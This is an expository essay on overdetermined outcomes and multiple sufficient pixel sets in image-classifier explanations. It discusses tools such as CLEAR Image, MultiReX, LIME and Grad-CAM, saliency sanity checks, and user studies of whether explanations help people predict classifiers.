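An outcome is overdetermined when two or more causes are present and each would have been enough alone. The standard example in philosophy is a firing squad whose soldiers all shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Each shot would have killed him, so no single shot passes the but-for test. White, Ngan and colleagues (2021) write in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* that philosophers generally define the effect narrowly in such cases, so that all the causes have nearly the same impact. If one bullet would have killed the prisoner at once and another only after an hour, both were enough to kill him, but only the first was enough to kill him at once.

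A photograph of a cat is overdetermined if the classifier would label it "cat" from the ears and nose alone, and also from the tail and hind paws alone. Each pair is then a sufficient cause. The ears are part of a sufficient cause even though they are neither sufficient by themselves nor necessary. If we mask them, the classifier still labels the image "cat" because of the tail and hind paws.

### One vote or all three

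Whether to name one cause or all of them depends partly on what we require of an explanation. In the earlier election, where A, B and C all vote for a candidate who needs only one vote, Halpern's definition accepts each vote as an explanation, but Mothilal and colleagues accept only all three together. Both require an explanation to be sufficient, and A's vote is. Chockler and Halpern trace the disagreement to the condition about necessity:

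- Halpern requires at least one part of the explanation to belong to a cause. The rest of that cause may lie outside the explanation.
- Mothilal and colleagues require the explanation to contain a whole cause.

A cause here is a smallest set of votes that would all have to change for the candidate to lose. When all three people vote for her, the only such set is all three votes. A's vote meets Halpern's condition because it is part of that set. Mothilal and colleagues require an explanation to contain the whole set, so A's vote alone doesn't meet their condition.

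Halpern's condition has to hold however the other people vote. Suppose that A votes for the candidate, and that B and C are each equally likely to vote or abstain. A's vote satisfies the condition with probability 1. A's vote alone contains a whole cause only if B and C both abstain, which has probability 1/4. The votes of A and B together contain a whole cause if C abstains, which has probability 1/2. Only the votes of all three together contain a whole cause with probability 1.

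For the cat, the stricter condition would require one whole pair and one part of the other, such as the ears, nose and tail. Chockler and Halpern write that only the conjunction of all the pairs would qualify, but by the conditions they state, that conjunction contains parts we could drop. "Ears, nose and tail" is an odd answer to the question of why the classifier returned "cat", since the tail doesn't contribute to the label without the hind paws. Halpern's condition suits that question better, but the stricter one is useful to somebody who also wants to know what would remove the label.

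### Swapping in parts of a healthy X-ray

White and colleagues built a tool, CLEAR Image, that reports overdetermination explicitly. They tried it on chest X-rays of patients with a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. For each X-ray, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Use an image generator to draw a healthy version of the same X-ray, which serves as the foil.
2. Divide the X-ray into segments, guided by where the two versions differ and by how the classifier responds.
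3. Replace segments with their healthy counterparts, in every combination of one to four, and run the classifier on each result. This reveals the label-changing sets of up to four segments.
4. Add more pictures with random replacements, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's probability of disease from which segments are still the original ones.

The regression has the form

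$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_n s_n)}},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if segment $i$ comes from the diseased original and 0 if it comes from the healthy version. A sum of 0 in the exponent's brackets gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 4.6 gives 99%. White and colleagues define the effect as a probability above 99%.

In one X-ray, the intercept $b$ was −4.9, so the healthy version had a probability of disease of about 1%. Segment 9 had a weight of 11.7. If we paste only this segment into the healthy version, the sum is −4.9 + 11.7 = 6.8, which is above 4.6 and gives a probability of 99.9%. Segment 11 alone also brings the sum above 4.6, so each segment is a sufficient cause and the X-ray is overdetermined.

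The tool had to replace four segments (4, 9, 11 and 12) to change the label to "healthy". Segments 4 and 12 do not count as sufficient causes, because neither alone brings the probability above 99%. But the four segments form a label-changing set, so leaving any one of them in place would have kept the label. The number of sufficient causes therefore depends on how high a probability we require.

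### Why adding up the contributions goes wrong

LIME also fits a regression, but a linear one, in which each feature adds a fixed amount to the probability whatever else is visible. White and colleagues point out that this is incorrect for overdetermined outcomes. Two segments are enough to see why. If all combinations count equally, these are the best-fitting linear predictions for a classifier that needs either segment and for one that needs both:

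| Segments present | Either is enough: true probability | Linear prediction | Both are needed: true probability | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

When either of two segments is enough for the classification, adding the second doesn't raise the probability if the first is already present. The linear model still has to add the same amount for the second segment, so it predicts a probability of 125% when both are present.

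The scores are even more misleading than the predictions. Each segment gets a coefficient of 0.5 in both cases, and only the intercept differs. A user who sees only the scores can't tell whether the two segments are alternatives or parts of a single cause. (LIME gives more weight to pictures that resemble the original, which changes the numbers but not the form of the model.)

Logistic regression works better here because its curve flattens out. Segments 9 and 11 together bring the sum to more than 16, but the probability still cannot exceed 1.

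However, the sum inside the formula only adds separate feature weights, which is too simple for the photograph of the cat. If the label requires a total weight of $t$, the ears and nose must together reach $t$, and so must the tail and hind paws, so the four weights add up to at least $2t$. But the ears and tail must together fall short of $t$, and so must the nose and hind paws, so the same four weights add up to less than $2t$. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions. The formula would need extra terms for combinations of features, but White and colleagues switched those terms off in the X-ray experiments. By default, their tool also reports only single-segment sufficient causes.

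White and colleagues derive the list of sufficient causes from the regression equation and don't test it directly. They do check the equation against the classifier for the label-changing sets. When they replaced the four segments, the equation predicted a probability of 0.08 and the classifier gave 0.09. This suggests the equation is accurate when the disease is removed from a diseased X-ray, but it doesn't confirm that segment 9 alone would make a healthy X-ray look diseased. Pasting segment 9 into a healthy X-ray and running the classifier once would test that.

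White and colleagues evaluated CLEAR Image on 95 X-rays and 100 synthetic pictures, using two networks for each set. A hospital doctor had outlined the fluid in the X-rays. They divided each picture into 49 squares and checked the squares from highest to lowest saliency score until they had hit every outlined region. Each method's score was the share of checked squares that hit an outlined region. CLEAR Image outperformed Grad-CAM, LIME and Extremal Perturbation by an average of 27% on the X-rays and 31% on the synthetic pictures. It found 17% of the X-rays to be overdetermined.

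A map can match the doctor's outlines without showing what the classifier responded to. The comparison on X-rays also favours CLEAR Image, because the researchers restricted the generated changes to the lungs, so it could not highlight anything outside them, while the other tools could. If the classifier had responded to a mark in the corner of the X-ray, CLEAR Image could not have highlighted it and might have scored better as a result.

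The synthetic pictures make a fairer test because the correct rule is known. A picture counts as diseased if its large ellipse contains a square and the picture also has either a triangle or a small ellipse with a thin outline. For a picture with all three signs, the regression correctly showed that the square was necessary and that either of the other two signs was enough to complete the cause.

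### How many pictures have several sufficient sets?

One picture can have very many sufficient sets. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2024) imagine a classifier that checks whether at least half of the pixels are green. In a completely green picture, any half of the pixels is a minimal sufficient set, so a picture with 20 pixels has 184,756 of them. They prove that no picture of the same size can have more, and that finding a second set is in general no easier than finding the first.

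Most of the pixel sets that are sufficient for a label would look alike to a person. If we cut a photograph of a dog into thin horizontal strips, the odd strips and the even strips might each be enough for the classifier to output "dog". The two sets share no pixels, but people would see the same dog in both. A tool therefore has to look for sets that differ visibly, and someone has to decide how much they may overlap.

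In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each picture into a grid of 49 patches. They counted a set of patches as sufficient if it kept at least 90% of the original confidence and no smaller set within it did. Their search starts from several promising patches, adds one patch at a time to each, and keeps only the best combinations at every step. They ran it on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with the VGG network. About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient set of at most 10 patches, about a fifth of the picture.

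With their widest search, Shitole and colleagues found only one sufficient set in 79% of the photographs, and two or more in 18%, when the sets could not share any patches. They also report an average of about two sets per photograph, but their own breakdown implies about 1.2. The breakdown is probably right. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening ran the same program on 3,923 ImageNet photographs and found only one set for 83% of them.

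Their own tool, MultiReX, has no fixed grid. It starts from ReX's ranking of the pixels and treats it as a landscape in which the most important pixels are the highest:

1. Place a circle at a random position and mask everything outside it.
2. If the classifier doesn't return the original label, enlarge the circle a few times. If that fails too, move it a step, preferably towards higher ground, and start again from the original size.
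3. Once the label returns, remove the lowest pixels inside the circle for as long as the label stays.
4. Repeat from new positions, ten times by default, and then discard the sets that overlap the others most until no two overlap by more than the chosen limit.

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening set the limit, which uses the Dice coefficient, to zero for the experiment, so no two sets could share a pixel. MultiReX found two or more sets for 96% of the 3,923 photographs when the classifier was the network VGG19. It found exactly two for 69%, exactly three for 21%, and nine for one photograph.

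The extra sets can expose a fault in the network. In a photograph that VGG19 labelled "tennis racket", the first set was part of the racket and the second was the player's shorts. The network returned "tennis racket" for the shorts alone. Someone who saw just the first set would have thought the network had recognised only the racket.

However, the figure of 96% depends heavily on the network and on how much confidence a set has to keep. A later version of the paper adds three networks (ResNet50, ViT-B/32 and ConvNext-Large) and a variant of MultiReX that requires 90% of the original confidence. From the counts for VGG19 and two of the added networks, we can work out the share of ImageNet photographs with two or more sets:

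| Network | MultiReX, label only | MultiReX, label and 90% confidence | Shitole and colleagues' search, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 96% | – | 17% |
| ViT-B/32 | 31% | 5% | 10% |
| ConvNext-Large | 98% | 13% | 28% |

For ConvNext, almost every photograph has more than one set of pixels sufficient to produce the label, but only a minority have more than one sufficient to produce it with nearly full confidence. The vision transformer has fewer sufficient sets in both cases, perhaps because each set takes up more of the picture and leaves less room for another.

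The table also suggests that the paper's main comparison understates the older search. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening report 96% for MultiReX and 11% for the older search, but they had altered the older search so that every set must keep the label. They also lowered its confidence threshold from 90% to 40%. They describe this as more favourable to the older search, but it may have had the opposite effect, because a set that keeps only 40% of the confidence is more likely to lose the label and be rejected by the altered program. At 90%, the unaltered search finds several sets more often than MultiReX on both networks where we can compare them, and at least 97% of its results there also keep the label. MultiReX finds smaller sets, since it isn't tied to patches that each cover 2% of the picture.

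### Showing people more than one cause

Shitole and colleagues also designed the Structured Attention Graph, which displays several sufficient sets. The graph shows up to three sets at the top, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each set, it shows the versions with one patch removed, each with the classifier's confidence, and below those, versions with another patch removed. A branch ends when the confidence falls below 40%. If removing a patch causes a large drop in confidence, the patch mattered in that combination.

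To test the graph, they recruited 60 engineering students and divided them into three groups. Each student answered ten questions about different photographs. Each question showed two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and the student had to say for which copy the classifier would be more confident of the original label. One group had the graph, another had heat maps from Grad-CAM, and the third had heat maps from a similar tool, I-GOS.

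The students with the graph got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS, 5.3 for Grad-CAM and 5 for guessing. They were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while students with the heat maps were almost equally confident either way. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later summary by the same research group, reports an average accuracy of 57% with no explanation, so people did slightly worse with the heat maps, although the difference was not significant. The summary suggests that the heat maps may have misled people into focusing on a single cause.

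The graph's advantage is large, but the task suited it. The questions were about covering parts of a picture, and the graph shows the classifier's confidence when parts are missing. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the relevant sets in the graph. They may therefore have partly looked up the answers rather than understood the classifier.

In a follow-up with 40 more students, those who saw only the top sufficient sets, without the versions that had patches removed, scored significantly lower than students with the complete graph. Students who had the graph but couldn't click on it also scored significantly lower, though still significantly higher than the groups with heat maps. People took longer to read the graph than a heat map.

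### What a deletion score does to a starfish

Overdetermination also affects how researchers judge a saliency map. ReX's map of a starfish photograph has several peaks, and Chockler and colleagues extracted several sufficient sets from it. They reject the deletion score as a measure of a map's quality because of pictures like this one.

In a made-up example, a photograph of a starfish has 20 patches, ten of sand and two for each of the five arms. The classifier returns "starfish" with a confidence of 1 whenever both patches of at least one arm are visible. A good ranking of the patches is supposed to have a high insertion score, measured by restoring patches in ranked order, and a low deletion score, measured by masking them in that order.

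| Ranking | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| One arm after another, then the sand | 0.925 | 0.425 |
| One patch of every arm, then their other patches, then the sand | 0.725 | 0.225 |
| One arm, then the sand, then the other arms | 0.925 | 0.925 |

The first ranking lists all five causes before anything irrelevant. Its deletion score is still poor, because the label remains until we mask the fifth arm. If sand covered four of the arms, an equally good ranking would score 0.025, because masking one patch would remove the label. The first ranking's score is higher because the picture contains more causes, not because the map is faulty. The second ranking gets a better deletion score by damaging every arm at once, even though its first five patches together are not enough to produce the label.

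The third ranking shows that deletion scores still have some use. It ranks four of the five arms below the sand, but its insertion score is as good as the first ranking's because one arm is enough to bring back the label. We can tell only from the deletion score that the map missed the other four. Comparing deletion scores for the same picture can therefore be informative if we also look at the insertion scores. An average over many pictures is harder to interpret because some pictures have one cause and others have several.

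### One cause, several causes or a summary

Naming one sufficient set is the shortest way to say correctly what was enough for the label, but it leaves out the other sufficient sets. A reader shown only the cat's ears and nose may expect the label to disappear when those are covered, and one shown only the racket will not learn about the shorts.

A list of several sets avoids this but depends on more decisions, such as how much overlap to permit and how much confidence to require. These decisions can determine whether an image seems to have one cause or five. A list can also look complete when it is not. MultiReX makes ten attempts from random positions by default and can miss some sets, so the classifier might keep the label even if we masked every set on the list.

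A saliency map summarises the whole picture at once but does not show how its parts combine. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening write that two separate peaks "clearly indicate" several explanations. They may often be right, but a classifier that needs to see both headlights of a car would also produce two peaks. For a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a man, their tool found that a thin strip of the bus on the left was enough for the label. The tool had to run the classifier on the strip to establish this, because the heights of the peaks do not show whether one of them is enough alone. The graph by Shitole and colleagues shows how parts combine, but it uses coarse patches and takes longer to read.

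When a map has two peaks, three more runs of the classifier would settle most of the doubt about whether they are separate causes or parts of one. We can run it on each peak alone and on the picture with both peaks masked. If each peak alone gives the original label, each is a sufficient cause. If neither does, they may be parts of one cause, which we could test by restoring both to a blank picture. If the classifier still gives the original label with both masked, the picture contains another cause that the map doesn't show. ReX already needs about 2,000 runs to draw the map, so the extra computation is negligible.

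## Why correct selections often look wrong to people

Running the classifier on a set of pixels shows whether the set is enough for the label, but a person looking at the same pixels may see no reason for the label. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the classifier responds to, and intuitive if a person readily understands it and accepts it as a reason for the label. An explanation can be faithful without being intuitive, or intuitive without being faithful.

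A faithful explanation may be unintuitive because people can't recognise what the pixels show, or because they recognise it but don't accept it as a reason. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain et al., 2020) mentions a cancer classifier that did well on its test images but based its decisions on rulers, which were in the photographs when dermatologists already suspected cancer. A ruler is easy to recognise, but no doctor would accept it as a sign of cancer. Highlighting the patient's skin instead would give a more intuitive but false explanation.

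### Five per cent of the pixels

Carter and colleagues mainly studied pixels that people cannot read. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, such as ships and birds. They repeatedly masked whichever pixel reduced a network's confidence in its label the least, until only 5% of the picture was left, or about 51 pixels. These are the accuracies of three convolutional networks:

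| Network | Complete pictures | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network trained only on the selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% |

The original networks were trained on complete pictures, but they did almost as well on the selected pixels, with slightly higher confidence on average.

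Four people tried to classify 100 pictures that the networks had classified correctly and with high confidence. They saw only the selected 5% of each picture and were right 19.2% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% right on complete pictures. Carter and colleagues say that a classifier "overinterprets" a picture when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to people.

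Only four people took part, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. It does not show that people need more pixels than networks do, because the search chose the pixels to suit the network. If the search instead removed the pixels that people need least, the remaining 5% would probably look different, and people might do much better on them.

The original networks were also bound to do well, since the search kept the pixels that preserved their own predictions. The last column of the table is better evidence, and Carter and colleagues conclude from it that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns. But which pixels remain depends on the first network's prediction, so a new network could partly learn to recover that prediction from the choice of pixels. This possibility fits the finding that pixels a ResNet18 classified with 94.8% accuracy gave only 26% to 29% with three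 other networks trained on complete pictures, including another ResNet18.

On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of the picture to be at least 90% confident. The sufficient pixels often lay outside the object, for example in the bamboo for "giant panda" and in the sky for "traffic light". The sky was enough for the label, but this doesn't show that the network ignored the traffic light, which could also have been sufficient on its own. The location of the selected pixels also depends on the search method. Carter and colleagues used a faster method for ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 that method was more likely than the slower one to select pixels at the edges of the picture.

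These results date from 2020 and the network designs were already several years old, but small parts of a picture are still enough for some later networks. In the 2026 comparison by Chockler and colleagues, ReX's sets averaged 2.9% of an ImageNet photograph for ConvNext-Large but 16.9% for a vision transformer. These sets only had to keep the label, not a high confidence, and Chockler and colleagues did not test whether people could classify them. Some examples, such as the rear tyre of a bus, are easy to recognise. ReX narrows down rectangles, so its pixels tend to lie together, while a search that removes single pixels can leave scattered dots. Whether a sufficient set looks like nonsense may therefore depend partly on how we search for it.

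The size of a set is an unreliable sign that the classifier made a mistake. Carter and colleagues found that sets were larger for correctly classified pictures than for misclassified ones, while Kelly and colleagues found the opposite in all 15 of their networks. The two studies used different datasets, and only Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence.

There is better evidence that relying on a few scattered pixels is a weakness in the classifier. Carter and colleagues trained and tested networks with a random 20% of the pixels missing, which made the sufficient sets larger. Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 percentage points on ordinary pictures but rose by 5 to 6 points on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted ones.

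### Maps that look right whatever the network has learned

A convincing explanation can be worse than a baffling one because people are less likely to check it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any classifier. An edge detector would draw a bird's outline whatever the label was, even though the outline seems a plausible reason for the label "bird".

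"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. In the weight test, we compute a map for a trained network, replace the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compute the map again. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so its map should look quite different. In the label test, we shuffle the labels of the training pictures and train a new network until it has memorised them. This network does no better than guessing on new pictures, so its maps should also differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

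Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, failed the weight test because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. Combining it with Grad-CAM failed too. In the label test, Guided Backpropagation's maps did change, but for a handwritten zero they still gave positive importance to most of the digit. An analyst could easily have mistaken them for maps of a working classifier.

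After several of the network's layers were randomised, the Integrated Gradients map still looked like the bird in the photograph. The ranking of pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, also stayed similar. When the signs were included, the correlation with the original ranking dropped to about zero. So the map contains information about the network that a viewer who looks only at its shape will miss.

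The simpler method of multiplying each pixel value by its gradient had the same fault, and in this case the reason is easy to see. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the pixel's value and $S$ is the class score. If the background is black and black has the value 0, every background pixel gets a score of 0, whatever the gradient is. The shape of the digit then appears in the map even if the network has learned nothing about digits.

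*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats the weight test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. Passing it proves little, because a map of meaningless noise would pass if the noise depended on the network's weights. Grad-CAM also passes, although it often produces nearly the same map for two different labels. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies the test to a new kind of vision transformer and reports that the maps change considerably once all the blocks are randomized.

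A sufficient set that we have checked by running the classifier is safer in this respect, because its pixels must produce the label in the trained network whether or not people approve of the selection.

### Do explanations help people predict a classifier?

Asking people to predict what the classifier will do is a better test of an explanation than asking whether they approve of it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran such a test with 1,150 people recruited online. Each participant studied five pictures with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new pictures, and repeated this twice. Most groups also saw a saliency map with each of the five pictures, but nobody saw maps while making predictions. One group saw no maps, and another saw control maps from a program that marks eye-catching regions without using the classifier.

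There were three tasks:

- a classifier for huskies and wolves that went by the background, such as snow or grass
- a classifier for the leaves of two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape
- ResNet50's labels for red foxes and kit foxes, where half of the pictures shown were ones it had misclassified

These are the shares of correct predictions in the last round, for some of the groups:

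| Maps during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Control | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradients | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Masking with a sliding patch | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

(SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the picture.)

Grad-CAM's maps helped people a lot with the huskies and wolves. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave small but statistically significant improvements on the leaves over all three rounds. None of the six methods helped with the foxes.

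Snow is a poor reason to call an animal a wolf, yet the maps that highlighted the background produced the largest improvement. Participants could recognise the snow, though they probably wouldn't have expected the classifier to use it. So an explanation can be very useful without being fully intuitive, as long as people can see what it refers to.

Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on the foxes because a map shows where to look but not what to look for. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether their length, shape or colour matters. This fits their finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But the study had only three tasks, which differed in many other ways. The maps may instead have failed because ResNet50's mistakes about foxes follow no rule that anyone could learn from 15 pictures.

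They also found that methods with better deletion scores were, if anything, less useful to people. They take this as a warning about measures of faithfulness, but the problem may be more with deletion scores, which are misleading for pictures with several sufficient causes.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, asked whether explanations help people notice a classifier's mistakes. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each and tested four methods. Besides Grad-CAM, these were BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compare regions of the picture with patches from training pictures. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible labels and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would give 25%. They never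 saw the names of the labels. These are the results for photographs of 200 bird species:

| Method | Believed a correct prediction | Believed a wrong prediction | Picked the right label when the classifier was right | Picked it when the classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
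| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with each of the four methods. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that none of the methods yet reliably helps people make decisions.

The last column is weaker evidence against the explanations than it looks. If a classifier mistakes one bird for another, a faithful explanation shows what led to the wrong label, and it need not contain any clue to the right one. A fairer test is whether people can tell which label the classifier *returned*. With Grad-CAM, they could do this for 53.6% of the mistakes, so the maps told them something about the classifier even when they were almost no help in identifying the bird.

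Participants liked the explanations more than these results justify. On average, they said a classifier without explanations would have to be 6.2% more accurate before they preferred it for low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people to give fine-grained ratings to vague ideas, and hides the scores that a prototype network uses to classify a picture. Colin and colleagues object that Kim and colleagues simplified the more complex explanations, which makes the comparison unfair because complexity is part of what makes an explanation hard to use. Kim and colleagues also had no group without explanations, because the names of the labels were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to base its answers on.

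Colin and colleagues tested only heat maps, and Kim and colleagues tested heat maps and prototypes, so neither study covers minimal sufficient sets. Students did much better with Structured Attention Graphs, which do show these sets, but they could look at the graph while answering.

### Which human criteria have a counterpart in a picture?

Theories of how people choose causes suggest why correctly selected pixels often look wrong to people. Most of what follows is inference, because the experiments behind those theories used stories about fires and missing pens, not pixels.

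For an image classifier, the contrast is with another label, the foil, and a tool can look for the smallest change that would produce it. But an ordinary heat map may not show this contrast. Kim and colleagues showed participants four BagNet heat maps and asked which one belonged to the network's prediction. Participants only had to pick the map with the most activation. For bird photographs that BagNet had classified correctly, they chose the right map only 50.4% of the time, apparently because the maps for the leading labels looked alike.

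Masking tools mostly have no equivalent of abnormality. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's rule, a witness (the altered scenario used to show that something is a cause) counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. A photograph with a black square over the cat's tail is less normal than the original, so on a strict reading it couldn't show that the tail was a cause. Masking tools ignore this rule and treat all masked pictures alike.

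A search for the smallest sufficient set of causes could select a different cause from the one people would name. In experiments, when either of two causes would have been enough, people tend to name the more normal one. Suppose that most photographs of cats show the ears and eyes but few show the tail, and that in one photograph either the ears and eyes together or the tail alone would be enough for the classifier to output "cat". If the experiments carry over to pictures, people would rather hear about the ears and eyes. The search would return the tail because it is the smaller set, and people would find that odd even though the tail is sufficient.

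A tool like ReX also doesn't account for what the listener knows. In the story of the burned house, Alice chose her answer to suit what Bob knew and what he had to decide, but such a tool returns the same pixels to a child, a vet and the engineer who trained the network. The wolf and fox examples suggest that this matters. A map of the snow corrected a false assumption, while a map of a fox's face would only confirm what most people already believed.

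Pixels also lack names, whereas a person explaining a label can say "because of the pointed ears", which identifies a part and one of its properties. A set of pixels may cut across several parts, and even if it covers exactly one ear, the viewer has to guess which property of the ear matters.

### Putting the selected features into words

Concept-based methods try to supply the missing information about what in the image mattered. Some, such as the early method TCAV, start from words. People have to collect example pictures for each TCAV concept by hand, and, as with the named concepts that Bjøru and colleagues used, the explanation can't include anything outside the vocabulary.

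Other methods find the concepts first and leave people to name them. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) takes many pictures that a network puts in one class and records the network's internal numbers just before its final layer in a table $A$, with a row for each picture. It then approximates the table as $A \approx UW^\top$, where each column of $W$ is a concept and $U$ records how much of each concept a picture contains. No entry of $U$ or $W$ is negative, so concepts can only add to each other. A person can then look at the patches with the most of one concept and notice, for example, that they all show fur.

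The approximation may be close and still change the network's answers. For COCO photographs of trains that the network had all labelled correctly, an earlier method called CRAFT reconstructed numbers from which the final layer returned the right label only 40% of the time. FACE therefore adds a second term and minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW^\top \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}\bigl(h(A)\,\|\,h(UW^\top)\bigr).$$

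Here $h$ is the final layer, KL measures how much the class probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the original numbers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. With FACE, the classifier still gave every picture in the same test the right label when it used the reconstructed numbers.

The two methods can rank different concepts as most important. For rabbits, CRAFT's top concept was the head, while FACE's was the fur on the body. For people with grey hair, CRAFT highlighted the hair, and FACE highlighted facial features. Bhusal and colleagues write that models "are not constrained to use human-understandable cues" and use whatever features reduce training error.

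The general point is right, because training adjusts a network's coefficients to reduce its errors, and nothing in the usual procedure favours a cue because people have a word for it. The examples are weaker evidence. Bhusal and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls when they remove the most important concepts, on a scale where higher is better. With the network ResNet-34, FACE scored 0.89 on ImageNet and CRAFT scored 0.75. On the celebrity photographs, where the grey-hair example comes from, the scores were 0.64 and 0.60. These scores are weak evidence that the classifier relies on the face and not the hair. Masking the hair in the photographs and running the classifier would test this more directly.

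FACE also describes a whole class rather than a single picture. Even if fur is the main concept for rabbits, we don't know what mattered in a photograph that shows only a rabbit's head.

A concept's name can be misleading. Kim and colleagues cite a study of concept bottleneck models in which the learned concepts did not correspond to the real-world ones. It is also unclear whether concept-based explanations help people. Bhusal and colleagues didn't test their explanations on people and call such tests critical future work. Colin and colleagues describe a study in which people looked for the features that biased a classifier of artificial pictures. Neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations helped them do this better than no explanation.

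### Should an explanation match what people expect?

Carter and colleagues think an explanation method should not steer its output towards human expectations. If a classifier relies only on pixels that mean nothing to people, a faithful method has to return those pixels. A method that returned what people expect could mislead users into thinking that the classifier works as intended. For the classifier that relied on rulers, such a method might have hidden the fault that its developers needed to find.

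Still, an explanation that nobody can follow is of little use. Colin and colleagues point out that a list of all a network's parameters would be entirely faithful but help no one. They think the most useful explanations lie somewhere between complete faithfulness and complete simplicity.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an explanation can be easy to read without being what people expect. The snow behind the wolf, for example, was easy to read but unexpected. A tool can aim for connected regions, whole parts or a handful of concepts without favouring the ones people hope to see.

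Making an explanation easier to read can make it less accurate. If we expand a few pixels to a whole ear, we include pixels that the classifier doesn't need. If a picture has several sufficient sets of pixels and we show only the most recognisable one, we may hide a fault. For example, showing only the tennis racket would hide the fact that the player's shorts are also sufficient for the classification.

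Another approach is to change the classifier. Carter and colleagues mention methods that train a network to keep its saliency maps within regions that people have marked as relevant. If this worked, faithful explanations would be more likely to be intuitive. But people have to mark the regions, and the training relies on saliency maps that may be wrong.

### Counting overlap with human outlines

Chockler and colleagues take both sides of this dispute in the same paper. In the introduction, they cite FACE for the view that a good explanation need not be intuitive. In the evaluation, they treat an explanation as better if its pixels lie within the outline a person drew around the object. They argue that these outlines best match what people consider acceptable.

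They measured this on two datasets with outlines, VOC2012 and ECSSD. These are the average shares of each tool's sets that lay inside the outline, for three of the tools:

| Dataset and network | ReX | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2012, ResNet50 | 64% | 32% | 30% |
| VOC2012, ConvNext | 63% | 33% | 30% |
| VOC2012, ViT | 55% | 17% | 26% |
| ECSSD, ResNet50 | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| ECSSD, ConvNext | 57% | 68% | 58% |
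| ECSSD, ViT | 53% | 25% | 55% |

ReX had by far the best overlap on VOC2012, but another tool did better on ECSSD with each network. The claim that ReX outperforms the other tools on overlap is therefore true only for VOC2012. It is unclear why the results on the two datasets differ so much.

On ECSSD with ResNet50, 38% of the average ReX set lay outside the object's outline. ReX may have included pixels that the classifier didn't need, or the classifier may have used the background. We can't tell which from the overlap, and only the first would be a fault in the explanation. Colin and colleagues object to such tests because using them means assuming that the classifier relies on the features that people would use.

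A program that traced objects and ignored the classifier would get a perfect overlap score, much as the edge detector produces a convincing saliency map. But such a program could not win this comparison by its outlines alone, because Chockler and colleagues scored only sets that had already kept the classifier's label on a blank background.

This allows a stronger defence of judging tools by their overlap with the object than the one they give. Every tool explained the same networks on the same photographs, so a network's use of the background gave no tool an obvious advantage. If the networks depend mainly on the object in most photographs, a tool whose sets fall outside the object more often than other tools' sets is probably adding irrelevant pixels. Overlap would then be reasonable evidence about a tool over thousands of pictures, though weak evidence about any single explanation. And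 if two sets are equally small and both keep the label, there is some reason to prefer the one that people can recognise.

The defence works only if the networks mainly use the object, and whether they do is part of what an explanation is supposed to find out. Carter and colleagues' results for Inception v3 cast some doubt on this assumption. The defence also fails when the object and the background are each sufficient, because the measure then gives a higher score to a tool that returns the object than to one that reveals the network's use of the background.

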